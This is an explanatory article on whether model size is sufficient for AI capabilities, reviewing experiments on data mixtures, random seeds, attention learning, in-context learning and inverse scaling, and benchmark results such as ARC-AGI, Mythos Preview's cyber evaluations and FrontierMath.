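If a small model misses a task because its features have low utility, making the task more frequent should help. Gu, Lyu and colleagues tested this in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) by mixing invented biographies into web text. A 70-million-parameter model memorized almost nothing about the people when biographies made up 10% to 25% of the text, but its accuracy rose steadily once the share passed 30%. At a 20% share, training until each biography had appeared about 3,000 times did not help. The threshold also appears in the loss on the biographies, so all-or-nothing scoring cannot explain it.

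Gu and colleagues explain the threshold much as Huang and colleagues do. A model with limited capacity lowers its loss most by storing whatever reduces loss most per unit of space. Below a certain frequency, storing the biographies reduces loss less than storing more detail about web text. A model can therefore fail to learn a set of facts that would fit within its storage limit. The same kind of threshold appeared for calculating the slope of a line between two points, so it isn't limited to facts.

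The experiments also give a rough estimate of how much more often a smaller model must see a fact to learn it. The minimum frequency was inversely proportional to model size raised to the power of 1.152, close to the exponent of 1.283 that the theory predicted. A model with a tenth of the parameters would have to see a fact about 14 times as often.

Deleting facts from the training data can increase the number a model learns. A 410-million-parameter model memorized almost none of 1.28 million biographies. When Gu and colleagues kept only 56.25% of them, each remaining biography appeared more often in training, and the model's accuracy over the original set rose to 39.8%. When they kept 62.5%, accuracy was nearly zero.

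The number of parameters a task requires therefore depends on the data mixture. In the example with the common and the rare task, raising the rare task from 1% to 5% of the data halves the critical width, even though the task and the kind of network stay the same. But the shares of all tasks must add up to 100%, so raising one task's share leaves less for the others. A network of width 5 that gains the rare feature loses the fifth feature of the common task. Similarly, when Gu and colleagues raised the share of biographies to 30% without deleting any, the 410-million-parameter model's average accuracy on five general tests fell by about two percentage points. A developer can raise the frequency of a few chosen tasks enough for a small model to learn them, but not the frequency of every rare task at once.

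## Testing whether scale is sufficient: chance, data and training method

If a large model lacks an ability, its size was not sufficient, but this doesn't show whether the model needed different training or just more parameters. To find out, researchers hold the size fixed and change something else, such as the random seed, the training data, the architecture or the prompt. If only some models of that size gain the ability, then that size makes the ability possible but doesn't guarantee it.

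### Same size, different seed

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained 200 small transformers at each of several sizes, varying only the random seed among models of the same size. They trained the models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the models split into two groups, one that had learned to add longer numbers and one that had not.

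When runs split like this, the average accuracy at a given size depends on q, the share of runs that succeed:

average accuracy = q × (accuracy of successful runs) + (1 − q) × (accuracy of failed runs)

Suppose successful training runs score 80%, failed runs score 0%, and a larger model size raises the probability of success, q, from 0.4 to 0.6. The average score then rises from 32% to 48%. A researcher who trains only one model of each size has a 36% chance of seeing the score jump from 0% to 80%, and a 16% chance of seeing it fall from 80% to 0%. In the addition models that Zhao and colleagues trained, the most common score jumped at a certain size, while the share of successful runs and their average accuracy mostly rose gradually. The runs still split into successes and failures when the researchers scored each answer by the loss on its worst-predicted token, so all-or-nothing grading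 did not cause the split.

Successful runs first appeared at model sizes where most runs still failed. The size at which an ability usually shows up can therefore be well above the smallest size at which a model can have it.

In a second task, the models were trained to count through up to 30 numbers and then tested on 60. Every one-layer model failed on the longer sequences, whatever its width, although all of them counted almost perfectly at the lengths used in training. Among four-layer models, extra width first lowered the average accuracy and then raised it. The average fell because fewer runs succeeded, even though the successful runs became steadily more accurate as width increased.

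Training hundreds of large language models from scratch is too expensive, so Zhao and colleagues approximated this with Qwen2.5, a family of open models. They replaced the last attention layer and the output layer with random values, then trained the models further on news text mixed with questions from MMLU, the exam benchmark. When MMLU made up 10% of the text, the 80 versions of the 500-million-parameter model split into a group with almost no correct answers and a group that scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. With more than 20% MMLU, all 80 scored around that level or better. The 1.5-billion-parameter model already did so at 10%. The failed group had mostly not learned to answer in the multiple-choice format, so the experiment is better evidence about learning a format than about gaining knowledge.

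A larger model can also be more consistent without being right. In another experiment, models learned to turn statements into questions. For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the correct question starts with "does", but a model that moves the first auxiliary verb starts with "doesn't". Three-layer models scored around 70% on such sentences. Most six-layer models scored 100%, but some scored 0% because they had learned the wrong rule.

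### Finding the right tokens to attend to

Baherwani and colleagues propose that identical training recipes can produce very different results because a transformer's attention heads have to learn which earlier tokens matter for a task, and some runs learn this late or never. Some of the smaller Pythia models never learned the string-repetition task, but all ten seeds succeeded at 160 million and 410 million parameters. The researchers found similar sudden changes when models continued a numbered list, completed a word that had appeared earlier, or inferred that John must be giving something to Mary and not to himself.

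To test whether attention was limiting the models, the researchers compared the last saved copy of a model that lacked the ability with the next copy, which had it. They ran the same text through both and made one attention head at a time in the earlier copy use the later copy's attention pattern. They ranked the heads by how much this raised the probability of the right token, then replaced the patterns of the top 16 at once, which closed most of the gap between the copies. So the earlier copy could already do much of the remaining work once its heads attended to the right tokens. But Pythia's later copies are only 1,000 training steps apart, so the experiment doesn't show that the model could have had the ability much earlier.

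Ordinary text has no single correct attention pattern, so Baherwani and colleagues also designed two tasks that each have one. In one task, the model reads a string of random binary digits and produces a second string of the same length. Each new digit depends on whether a fixed selection of the original digits contains an odd or even number of ones. The table gives the results after 10,000 training steps.

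| Length of the string | Digits that each answer depends on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Any number | Learned |
| 16 | 3 | Learned |
| 16 | 8 | Almost no progress |
| 32 | Between 2 and 31 | Almost always unlearned |

When the researchers pushed the attention heads towards the correct digits, a model of the same size learned the third case in under 1,000 steps. The other task used rows of cells in which each cell's next value depends on three neighbouring cells. With rows of 512 cells, models made no progress in 10,000 steps, but with help from the researchers they started to improve after about 100 steps, without being made larger.

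Adding parameters didn't reliably solve the problem either. More attention heads helped on both tasks, perhaps because each head is another chance to find the pattern. But one layer was enough to learn the binary task, while models with 8 or 12 layers failed to learn it in 10,000 steps. These are small models on artificial tasks, and the deeper ones might have learned the binary task with more training.

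The training data affect how long the search takes. Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, analysed a simplified model that has to find one relevant token in a sequence. Its attention starts out spread evenly, so in a sequence of T tokens the relevant one gets only 1/T of the weight and teaches the model very little. If the token appears B times, it gets B/T. The time before the sudden improvement is approximately proportional to

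T × √d / B

where d is the number of values that represent each token. Longer sequences delay the ability, and repetition within a sequence brings it forward. In a small standard transformer the effect was weaker but went in the same direction: doubling the repetitions cut the wait by about 43%.

### Data that produce in-context learning

In-context learning is the ability to learn a task from examples in the prompt, as GPT-3 does in few-shot prompting. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022), Chan, Santoro and colleagues asked which features of the training data produce this ability.

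The researchers trained small transformers on sequences of eight handwritten characters, each followed by a numerical label, and then a ninth character for the model to label. Each character kept the same label throughout training, so a model could memorise the labels or, if the ninth character had appeared earlier in the sequence, copy its label from there. To test for copying, they used characters the model had never seen and gave them the labels 0 and 1 at random. Only a model that used the examples in the sequence could beat 50% accuracy.

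Models with the same architecture and number of layers passed or failed depending on their data. They did better when more of the training sequences were "bursty", meaning that the character to be labelled appeared several times close together, as a name does in a news story, and when there were 1,600 kinds of character instead of 100, which made each one rarer. Both conditions were needed. Giving a character several possible labels and using drawings by different people also helped, because both make memorising harder.

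Most of these models either memorised training data or used the examples in their context, but large language models do both. Chan and colleagues got both abilities in one model by making a few characters common and most rare, with frequency proportional to 1/rank, roughly as for words in natural languages. When frequency fell much more steeply with rank, the model memorised the common characters and lost in-context learning. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (Azizian and Hasan, 2025) gives a theoretical account of a related trade-off, in which training data with more unusual tasks help a model identify an unfamiliar task from its examples but make it generalise worse when data are limited.

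Architecture also affected in-context learning. Chan and colleagues trained two older kinds of network, which read a sequence one item at a time and carry a summary forward, on the same data as the transformer. These networks had as many parameters and layers as the transformer, but neither did better than chance at in-context learning under any of the many training settings the researchers tried.

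### Abilities that fade with more training

Scale also includes the amount of training, and more training can remove an ability. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, repeated the character experiment but trained for up to 100 times as many steps. In-context learning appeared, then faded as the models came to rely on memorised labels. The training loss kept falling, so in this setting neither more training nor a lower loss was sufficient to keep the ability. Adding layers didn't reliably prevent the fading. Training on more kinds of character slowed it, and a penalty on large parameter values seemed to stop it.

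*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) later examined a two-layer model to see what replaced in-context learning. The model ended up recalling a character's usual label but giving it only if that label appeared somewhere in the prompt. This strategy and in-context learning used the same second-layer heads to copy a label into the answer. The model moved from one to the other as the first layer changed what it passed to those heads. When the researchers put an identical image of the character in the training prompts instead of another person's drawing of it, in-context learning lasted in both the two-layer model and a 12-layer one.

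In-context learning can fade in models trained on language as well as in those trained on handwritten characters. In *Dual Process Learning*, Anand, Lepori and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models could use a sentence's structure to tell nouns from adjectives when both were made-up words, as in "the gluck is wug". In BERT-type models, which learn by filling in missing words, this ability rose early in training and then dropped to chance. The researchers saw a similar decline in a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters. Models' use of context for familiar words declined much more slowly. However, some in-context learning remained after millions of training steps in one artificial setting in *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (2024).

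### Is in-context learning behind the other abilities?

In *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models Just In-Context Learning?*, Sheng Lu and colleagues argue that many reported emergent abilities come from in-context learning combined with remembered facts and knowledge of language. Solved examples in a prompt let a model use in-context learning, and they think instruction tuning (post-training on following instructions) lets it do so even without examples. They compared models with and without solved examples and instruction tuning. When both were absent, they found little evidence that larger models had gained new reasoning abilities.

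If Lu is right, a large pretrained model may not display an ability until prompting or post-training elicits it. But in-context learning itself differs between small and large models. For example, the 165-million-parameter model trained on simplified language did worse when its prompts contained solved examples. Lu's argument therefore reduces the number of abilities that count as emergent, but it does not show that size is unimportant for those that remain.

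Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025), in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, argue that in-context learning follows predictably from next-token training. Text comes from many different sources, and a model that works out which kind it is reading can predict the rest better. That makes the ability less surprising, though their experiments still showed sudden changes during training. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* argues, more philosophically, that debates about in-context learning, metrics and loss thresholds miss what emergence is. On this view, an ability is emergent because it arises from the joint behaviour of many simple parts. A small model's abilities could also arise this way, so this definition doesn't help decide whether size is sufficient.

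### Tasks on which larger models do worse

If size were sufficient for good performance, larger models wouldn't do worse than smaller ones. The Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest, offered money for tasks on which larger models do worse. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) report in *Inverse Scaling* that the contest drew 99 submissions. The organisers tested them on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, including private models that the contestants couldn't use, and gave prizes to 11. People agreed with the intended answers at least 98% of the time, so the tasks were not simply ambiguous.

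McKenzie and colleagues suggest four causes:

- Some tasks conflict with text that the model has memorised. One asks for a famous quotation with a different ending, and larger models tend to give the usual ending.
- A model may imitate faulty reasoning that is common in its training text.
- The question may contain an easier task that distracts from the real one. When the word "not" turns a question around, for instance, a model may answer the original question.
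- The examples in the prompt may be correct but misleading.

A task about betting illustrates the last cause. A bet with a 90% chance of losing $50 and a 10% chance of winning $20 has an expected value of 0.1 × 20 − 0.9 × 50 = −$43, so taking it is a mistake even if the player happens to win. In the prompt's examples, good bets win and bad bets lose, so a model can get them right by looking only at the outcome. In the final question, a bad bet wins or a good bet loses. *Agentic Large Language Models* notes that models started near chance on this task and fell below it at around 10²² operations of training compute. The larger models had become better at following the pattern in the examples, which gives the wrong answer to the final question.

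Some of these declines reversed in still larger models. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, tested Google's PaLM at four sizes up to 540 billion parameters. The largest used about 4.5 times as much training compute as Chinchilla. As size increased, performance fell and then rose on six of the 11 tasks, rose throughout on one, and kept falling on four. Adding a single solved example to the prompt turned those four declines into flat or U-shaped curves. When the prompt also showed written reasoning, models of every size were almost perfect at one of the logic tasks.

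Wei and colleagues suggest that small models can do neither the real task nor the distracting one, medium-sized models learn the distracting one, and the largest learn to ignore it. They didn't test this explanation. The counting experiment by Zhao and colleagues suggests that the share of successful runs may instead dip at certain sizes, and curves based on one run per size can't distinguish the two explanations. A U-shape also doesn't mean that the largest model has solved the task. On several of these tasks, PaLM's largest version did no better than its smallest.

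Newer models show similar reversals on other tests. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) reports that models with up to 10 billion parameters beat models with at least 70 billion on 115 of 1,485 problems. The smaller models averaged 66.1% on these problems and the larger ones 41.5%. The size of that gap means little by itself, because the problems were selected for the smaller models' better performance, and some may have qualified by chance.

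*On the Limits of Scale* (2026) finds similar cases in models that handle both images and text, and tests how many persist when the prompt changes. It covers 375 cases in which the smaller of two models had done better. When both models wrote out their reasoning, the typical gap shrank to zero. The larger model did better in 101 cases but was still clearly worse in 96, about a quarter of the total. Many of the original failures therefore depended on how the models answered.

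### Telling "not sufficient" from "not large enough yet"

A model that fails a task may be too small, or it may lack something that extra size wouldn't supply. The most informative next step is usually to change something other than size.

| What happens after a model fails | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| A different seed, data mixture or prompt produces the ability at the same size | The model was large enough, but size was not sufficient |
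| With the same training recipe, a growing share of runs succeeds as size increases | Many failed runs may succeed at a larger size |
| Extra width never helps, but extra layers do | Total parameter count is the wrong measure |
| Performance falls as size increases | The trend may continue or reverse, so the cause needs testing |

The first result is the clearest. By directing attention to the right cells, Baherwani and colleagues showed that the network could do the task and had only failed to find the solution. The second result is harder to interpret, because a larger model may succeed where a smaller one would also have succeeded with a different seed. The larger model may also have room for rare tasks that the smaller one drops in favour of common ones, in which case changing the data could have the same effect as adding parameters.

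The fewer the runs, the less can be concluded from failure. If each run has a 30% chance of success, a single run will miss the ability 70% of the time, and nine runs are needed for at least a 95% chance of seeing it once or more. At 95% confidence, ten failures out of ten are compatible with a success rate as high as 26%. With 200 failures and no successes, the upper limit drops to about 1.5%.

Even 200 failed training runs are evidence only about the model size and training recipe that the researchers tested. No finite number of failures can rule out that some larger model would succeed. That would take an argument covering every model size, such as the proof that a fixed number of layers limits what a transformer can compute in one pass. At the largest scales, developers can't afford even ten full training runs, so they may be unable to tell whether a model lacks an ability because of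 its size or because of an unlucky random seed.

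## Separating scale from other causes in frontier models

The boldest claims about scale are about frontier models, the most capable models of their time, and these claims are the hardest to test. In the experiments with small transformers, researchers changed one factor and held the others fixed, but companies change many factors between frontier models and often don't publish a model's size or training data.

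### The scaling hypothesis and its critics

Soon after OpenAI announced GPT-3 in 2020, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern published the best-known version of the strong claim in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, that intelligence is just simple neural units and learning algorithms applied to varied experience at a very large scale. A weaker claim, that loss keeps falling along a scaling law, does not concern intelligence.

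Gwern argues, roughly, that neural networks learn the easiest way to predict their data. A small network with little data will memorise scattered sums. Internet text contains far too many sums to memorise, so with enough data and training, the simplest way to predict them all is to do arithmetic. In Gwern's view, the same pressure applies to every other regularity in the text. Gwern traces the idea to a few early neural-network researchers and lists *Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027*, two widely read forecasts of rapid AI progress, as later reading. Richard Sutton's argument against building human knowledge into AI systems is closely related.

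This claim is that scale is sufficient, not that it is necessary. Gwern grants that small models can provably match the performance of large ones, and asks why training finds such models so rarely. According to *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems*, extra scale keeps helping only while the training objective rewards better models of the data and the data contains almost unlimited structure that a network can learn.

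The psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis collected common-sense errors by GPT-3 and argued that enormous training sets at best make up for the lack of a model of the world. Steven Pinker agreed with them in a 2022 exchange with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, but he distinguished the question of whether people think the way GPT-3 does from the question of whether engineers can reach humanlike AI by enlarging such models. He thought people don't think that way, partly because GPT-3 needed about half a trillion words, while a child needs only three years of speech. He also doubted that enlarging the models would be enough without other mechanisms, such as a database of knowledge and step-by-step logic, and he considered "general intelligence" too vague a target.

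In 2025, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said that the age of scaling was giving way to a new age of research, because models still generalised much worse than people. Sara Hooker, also a machine learning researcher, argued that year that the link between training compute and performance had become unreliable, with small new models often beating large old ones.

Several of the specific predictions are now out of date. Pinker doubted that each larger GPT would avoid the blunders of the one before, and said that nobody was using GPT-3 to answer email or write a legal brief. People now routinely use language models for both. ARC Prize, which runs a series of puzzle tests, expected AI systems to keep needing more trial and error than people in unfamiliar games, but that prediction failed in 2026.

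These results do not refute the critics' broader point, because today's models differ from GPT-3 in more than size. They are trained with reinforcement learning as well as on text, they reason at length before answering, and many can run programs and keep notes. Supporters and critics of the scaling hypothesis can still disagree about whether these additions are minor or are the missing mechanisms. Resolving that disagreement requires measuring how much each addition contributed.

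### Five things that change together

Developers typically change the number of parameters, pretraining data, reinforcement learning, inference compute and tools between one generation of frontier models and the next. If the new model does something its predecessor could not, any of these changes, or a combination of them, could be responsible, a problem statisticians call confounding.

The factors also depend on one another. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), the AI researcher Beren Millidge explains that reinforcement learning began to work partly because pretrained models had become good enough to earn some reward without it. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 tries has less than a 10% chance of producing a success for training to reinforce in 100 tries. A model that solves it once in ten tries will almost certainly produce several. Better pretraining could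 therefore be essential to an ability that appears only after reinforcement learning, so it would be a mistake to credit either one with the whole gain.

### ARC-AGI

François Chollet, an AI researcher, published the first ARC-AGI puzzles in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The rules differ from puzzle to puzzle, so remembered facts help little. ARC-AGI-2 is a harder set of these puzzles, although *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that each one was solved by at least two untrained members of the public. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it.

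The table combines scores from ARC Prize's *Results* with some from its earlier posts.

| Model | Date | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 0% | – | – |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 5% | – | – |
| o3, preview version | December 2024 | 75.7% | – | – |
| o3, released version, medium effort | April 2025 | 53% | under 3% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | spring 2026 | – | – | 0.43% |
| GPT-5.6 | July 2026 | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.78% |
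| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.16% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | August 2026 | 87.5% | 42.4% | – |
| GPT-6 | September 2026 | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| GPT-6.2 | November 2026 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

For four years, larger pretraining runs barely raised scores on the ARC-AGI benchmark. Scores rose sharply with o3, an OpenAI model that writes out long reasoning. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, a preview version of o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% when it used 172 times as much compute. The extra inference compute roughly halved the failure rate, from 24.3% to 12.5%.

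The rise from 5% to 75.7% is harder to interpret because OpenAI had trained o3 on the public practice puzzles as well as on reasoning. OpenAI later released a different version, which scored 41% at low effort and 53% at medium, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025).

Parameter count explains little of the progress on the grid puzzles. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, with 27 billion parameters, scores 87.5% on the test where GPT-3, with 175 billion, scored zero. GPT-3's parameter count was therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for solving the puzzles. ARC Prize also lists a purpose-built network of about 7 million parameters that reached roughly 45%. In July 2026, Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling-Small beat the lab's own Inkling, which is more than three times its size, on both sets of grids, 84.0% to 79.5% and 40.1% to 36.5%. Like the results of other capable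 small models, these are evidence against a threshold in parameters but not against one in compute.

#### One model, many scores

Scores on the games went from almost nothing to almost perfect within months. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. The models repeatedly understood the immediate effect of a move but misunderstood the game as a whole. In July, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reported that ARC Prize attributed Opus 5's 30.2% to stronger logical reasoning. OpenAI responded that GPT-5.6 Sol could keep up if testers used its newest interface and two additional settings. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet conceded "a potential parity issue" but considered such settings acceptable if they are available to everyone and testers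 report them along with the cost.

In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* showed how large such effects can be. It compares two versions of the harness, the software that connects a model to a test. With the standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The other harness, which uses OpenAI's own features, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condenses long conversations. The table shows the same model's results with each harness at two levels of reasoning effort.

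| Reasoning effort | Notes only | Reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

All four scores come from the same parameters. Raising reasoning effort first adds 45.2 points, and the better harness then adds 35.9. Changing the harness first adds 80.5 points, and raising effort then adds only 0.6. The total gain is 81.1 points either way, but effort's contribution depends on the order, so no single figure for it is correct.

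The effort setting isn't a good measure of inference compute either. With notes only, the run at maximum effort cost about $26,000 and the run at low effort about $38,000. A model that learns a game sooner may need fewer moves, which would make up for longer thinking on each one.

With its reasoning preserved, Astra at maximum effort took fewer actions than the median successful person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize does not call Astra a general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and clear goals. Some models that do well on the ARC-AGI-2 grids still fail at the ARC-AGI-3 games. Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling 2 Small, for example, scored 81.7% on the grids and 2.55% on the games. Its size may explain the low game score, but given Astra's results, it would be worth trying a different harness before concluding this.

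### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave only selected partners access because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. In one test on known Firefox flaws, Anthropic's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, had produced two working attacks in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 working attacks. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write that Anthropic did not explicitly train these skills, which "emerged as a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy." They use "emerged" to mean untaught, and don't claim that the skills depend on the model's size.

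Millidge suspects that Anthropic did teach Mythos Preview its security skills, through reinforcement learning on security tasks. These tasks suit reinforcement learning well because there is plenty of software to practise on and a program can check whether an attack worked. Anthropic also already had a setup for training models to write code. The gains were largest in security, substantial in programming and smaller in most other areas, and in Millidge's experience a spike in one skill usually comes from training aimed at it. Millidge also guesses that Mythos Preview is much larger than earlier models, but expects size alone to bring broad and modest gains. Millidge has no inside information and calls the argument speculative, but it leads to the prediction that existing open models could reach similar skill within about a year if someone trained them in the same way.

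The training description in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) doesn't separate the effects of scale from other causes. It mentions web text, other datasets, text generated by other models and "substantial post-training", but doesn't give the model's size or list the reinforcement-learning tasks. The card also reports that Anthropic's models had been improving between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before on a combined index of many benchmarks, depending on where one divides the period. Anthropic credits human research for the gains it could identify, but withholds the details.

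The index somewhat supports the idea of general improvement. According to an Anthropic statement quoted in *Over eight months of progress in two*, Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above a trend of 13.6 points a year, which is about five months of progress. Claude Opus 4.7, released later, was close to the trend. But the index relies on Anthropic's internal benchmarks, few of which are hard enough to measure Mythos Preview precisely. A model could also have both improved generally and received security training.

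Outside tests confirm that the skills are real. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that the model succeeded on 73% of expert-level exercises. It was also the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts, although the simulation had no active defenders. Performance was still improving at the limit of 100 million tokens per attempt, so inference compute accounts for part of these results.

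Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about 15 benchmarks and places Mythos about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting known flaws, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months. The evidence is less clear for finding new flaws. Reported flaws rose steeply after Mythos was announced, but so did spending on finding them, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. The maintainers of curl, which is heavily checked software, received one report of a minor flaw and four false alarms.

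Epoch AI also found that an early version of Mythos Preview was about as good at security tasks as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and that the version Anthropic gave to partners in April was much better. If both versions are snapshots of one model, with the same number of parameters, the improvement came from later training. The comparison doesn't show whether that training included security tasks.

OpenAI's model also rose above the earlier trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. This makes an explanation specific to Anthropic less likely, but both companies could have built larger models, trained them on security, or done both. All of these tests measure what a finished model can do, and we would expect high scores from either cause.

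### Mathematics and inference compute

Tier 4 is the hardest level of FrontierMath, a collection of difficult mathematics problems run by the research organisation Epoch AI. When Epoch AI launched Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, as the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported that month in "The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!". These results show that language models can solve such problems, but not how much of the gain came from size, because the models had also changed in training and in how long they reasoned.

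The Navier–Stokes result is more direct evidence about inference compute. That same month, OpenAI published a solution to this problem, one of seven in mathematics that each carry a $1 million Millennium Prize. The computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, according to Live Science's September 2026 article "Why would you ruin your career?". If all of them worked throughout, that comes to 880,000 agent-hours, or about a century of work for a single agent.

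Simple repetition explains part of what so many agents can do. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the probability p that a single agent succeeds is one in 10,000, that agent will almost certainly fail, but there is a 63% chance that at least one of 10,000 agents will succeed. If p is one in 10 million, that chance falls to 0.1%. The model's training largely determines p, and the budget determines the number of agents, n. A large budget can therefore reveal an ability that ordinary use would miss, but it cannot make up for a p close to zero.

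Real agents can do worse or better than this formula predicts. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, which makes extra attempts less useful. Agents that share partial results can do better than isolated ones, because no single agent has to find every step. Extra attempts also help only if something can pick out the correct one. In mathematics, programs can check proofs, but in many other fields people would have to assess the answers from 10,000 attempts themselves.

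Human ideas may also have contributed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work by him and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. The dispute affects what we can conclude about the cause of the result, as well as who deserves credit, because a good hint can raise p with far fewer resources than a larger model needs.

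ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* notes that a model's score typically levels off as its thinking time grows, so spending more per attempt usually has diminishing returns. A test at one budget therefore doesn't show how a model would score at others, and which of two models scores higher can change as the budget rises.

### Attempts to divide the credit

Researchers have estimated algorithmic progress in AI as the improvement that extra training compute does not explain, much as economists usually attribute to better methods the growth that added machines do not explain. The best-known estimate, from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), is that better methods made pretraining about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. The paper's main model assumes this gain is the same at every scale of compute, because allowing the scaling exponents to change made little difference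 to the fit.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to trace the estimated gain in training efficiency to individual innovations. They removed innovations from a small transformer one at a time and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Together, the innovations they tested reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 10. Adding published estimates for the innovations they didn't test brought the total to less than a factor of 100.

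Most of the missing gain, they argue, depends on scale. They compared transformers with LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time. Suppose the excess loss of the old network falls as a/C^α with training compute C, and that of the new one as b/C^β, with β larger than α. The new network then needs less compute for the same loss by a factor of

f(C) = (a/b)^(1/β) × C^(1 − α/β)

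If α is 0.075 and β is 0.10, for example, f grows as C^0.25, so 10,000 times as much compute makes the saving ten times larger. A researcher with a small budget could test the new network and see little benefit.

In the experiments, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM was 7.9-fold at a high loss and 29-fold at a lower one. Extrapolated to 2023 levels of compute, the estimated gain from all the innovations is 3,360-fold. This is the product of a factor of 352 from replacing LSTMs with transformers, 3.7 from switching from OpenAI's scaling law to DeepMind's, and about 2.6 from everything else. The first two make up 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. The extrapolation is long, since the largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and Gundlach and colleagues did not test data or reinforcement learning. They cite a separate estimate that the move to reasoning models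 was equivalent to about a tenfold increase in pretraining compute.

If a method's benefit depends on compute, the question of how much of a capability gain came from scale has no single answer. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives an extreme example where capability equals min(A, T) × T, with A the quality of the algorithms and T the training compute. If A = 100 and T = 10, capability is 100. Doubling A changes nothing, while doubling T raises capability to 400. Algorithms still matter in this example, because the extra compute would have helped much less without good ones. The paper also suggests that laboratories may have found algorithms that suit large scale because they were scaling up. With less compute, researchers might have found different ones.

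Another approach is to compare many finished models. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) covers 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It relates each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, to its training compute, release period and developer. Ten times the compute raised the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.79, enough to lift a score of 50% to about 69%. Compute explained 32% of the variation across all the models. For the best-scoring model of each period, it accounted for 77% of performance early on and 88% later.

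Mertens and colleagues divided the variation using Shapley values, which average each factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could be added. For the four Astra scores above, this method would attribute 22.9 points to effort and 58.2 to the harness. Averaging treats every order equally, but it hides the fact that effort hardly matters once the better harness is in place.

The 88% figure also does not measure causation. Developers who can pay for the most compute can usually pay for better data and more staff too, so the figure includes the effects of whatever tends to accompany compute. Even so, models from a single developer differed greatly in efficiency after the researchers adjusted for release period. Those at the 10th percentile would have needed 41 times as much compute to match those at the 90th. The data also end before most reasoning models appeared.

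Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, compared the effects of newer text and newer training recipes experimentally. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a published recipe for building and training models and a public collection of text, then trained models using combinations of recipe and collection. They used the same tokenizer throughout, tuned the learning rate and looked for the best model size at each compute budget. At 10¹⁹ operations, newer text reduced the compute needed for a given score on ten fairly easy tests by a factor of 12.0, and newer recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

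Multiplying these gains together would give a 44-fold gain, but when both changed at once, the measured gain was 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years. Gundlach's team found a similar shortfall. Based on individual tests, the innovations they studied should have given a 21.7-fold saving, but the combined saving was only 7.9-fold. Gains measured separately can overlap, in which case combining them counts the same improvement twice.

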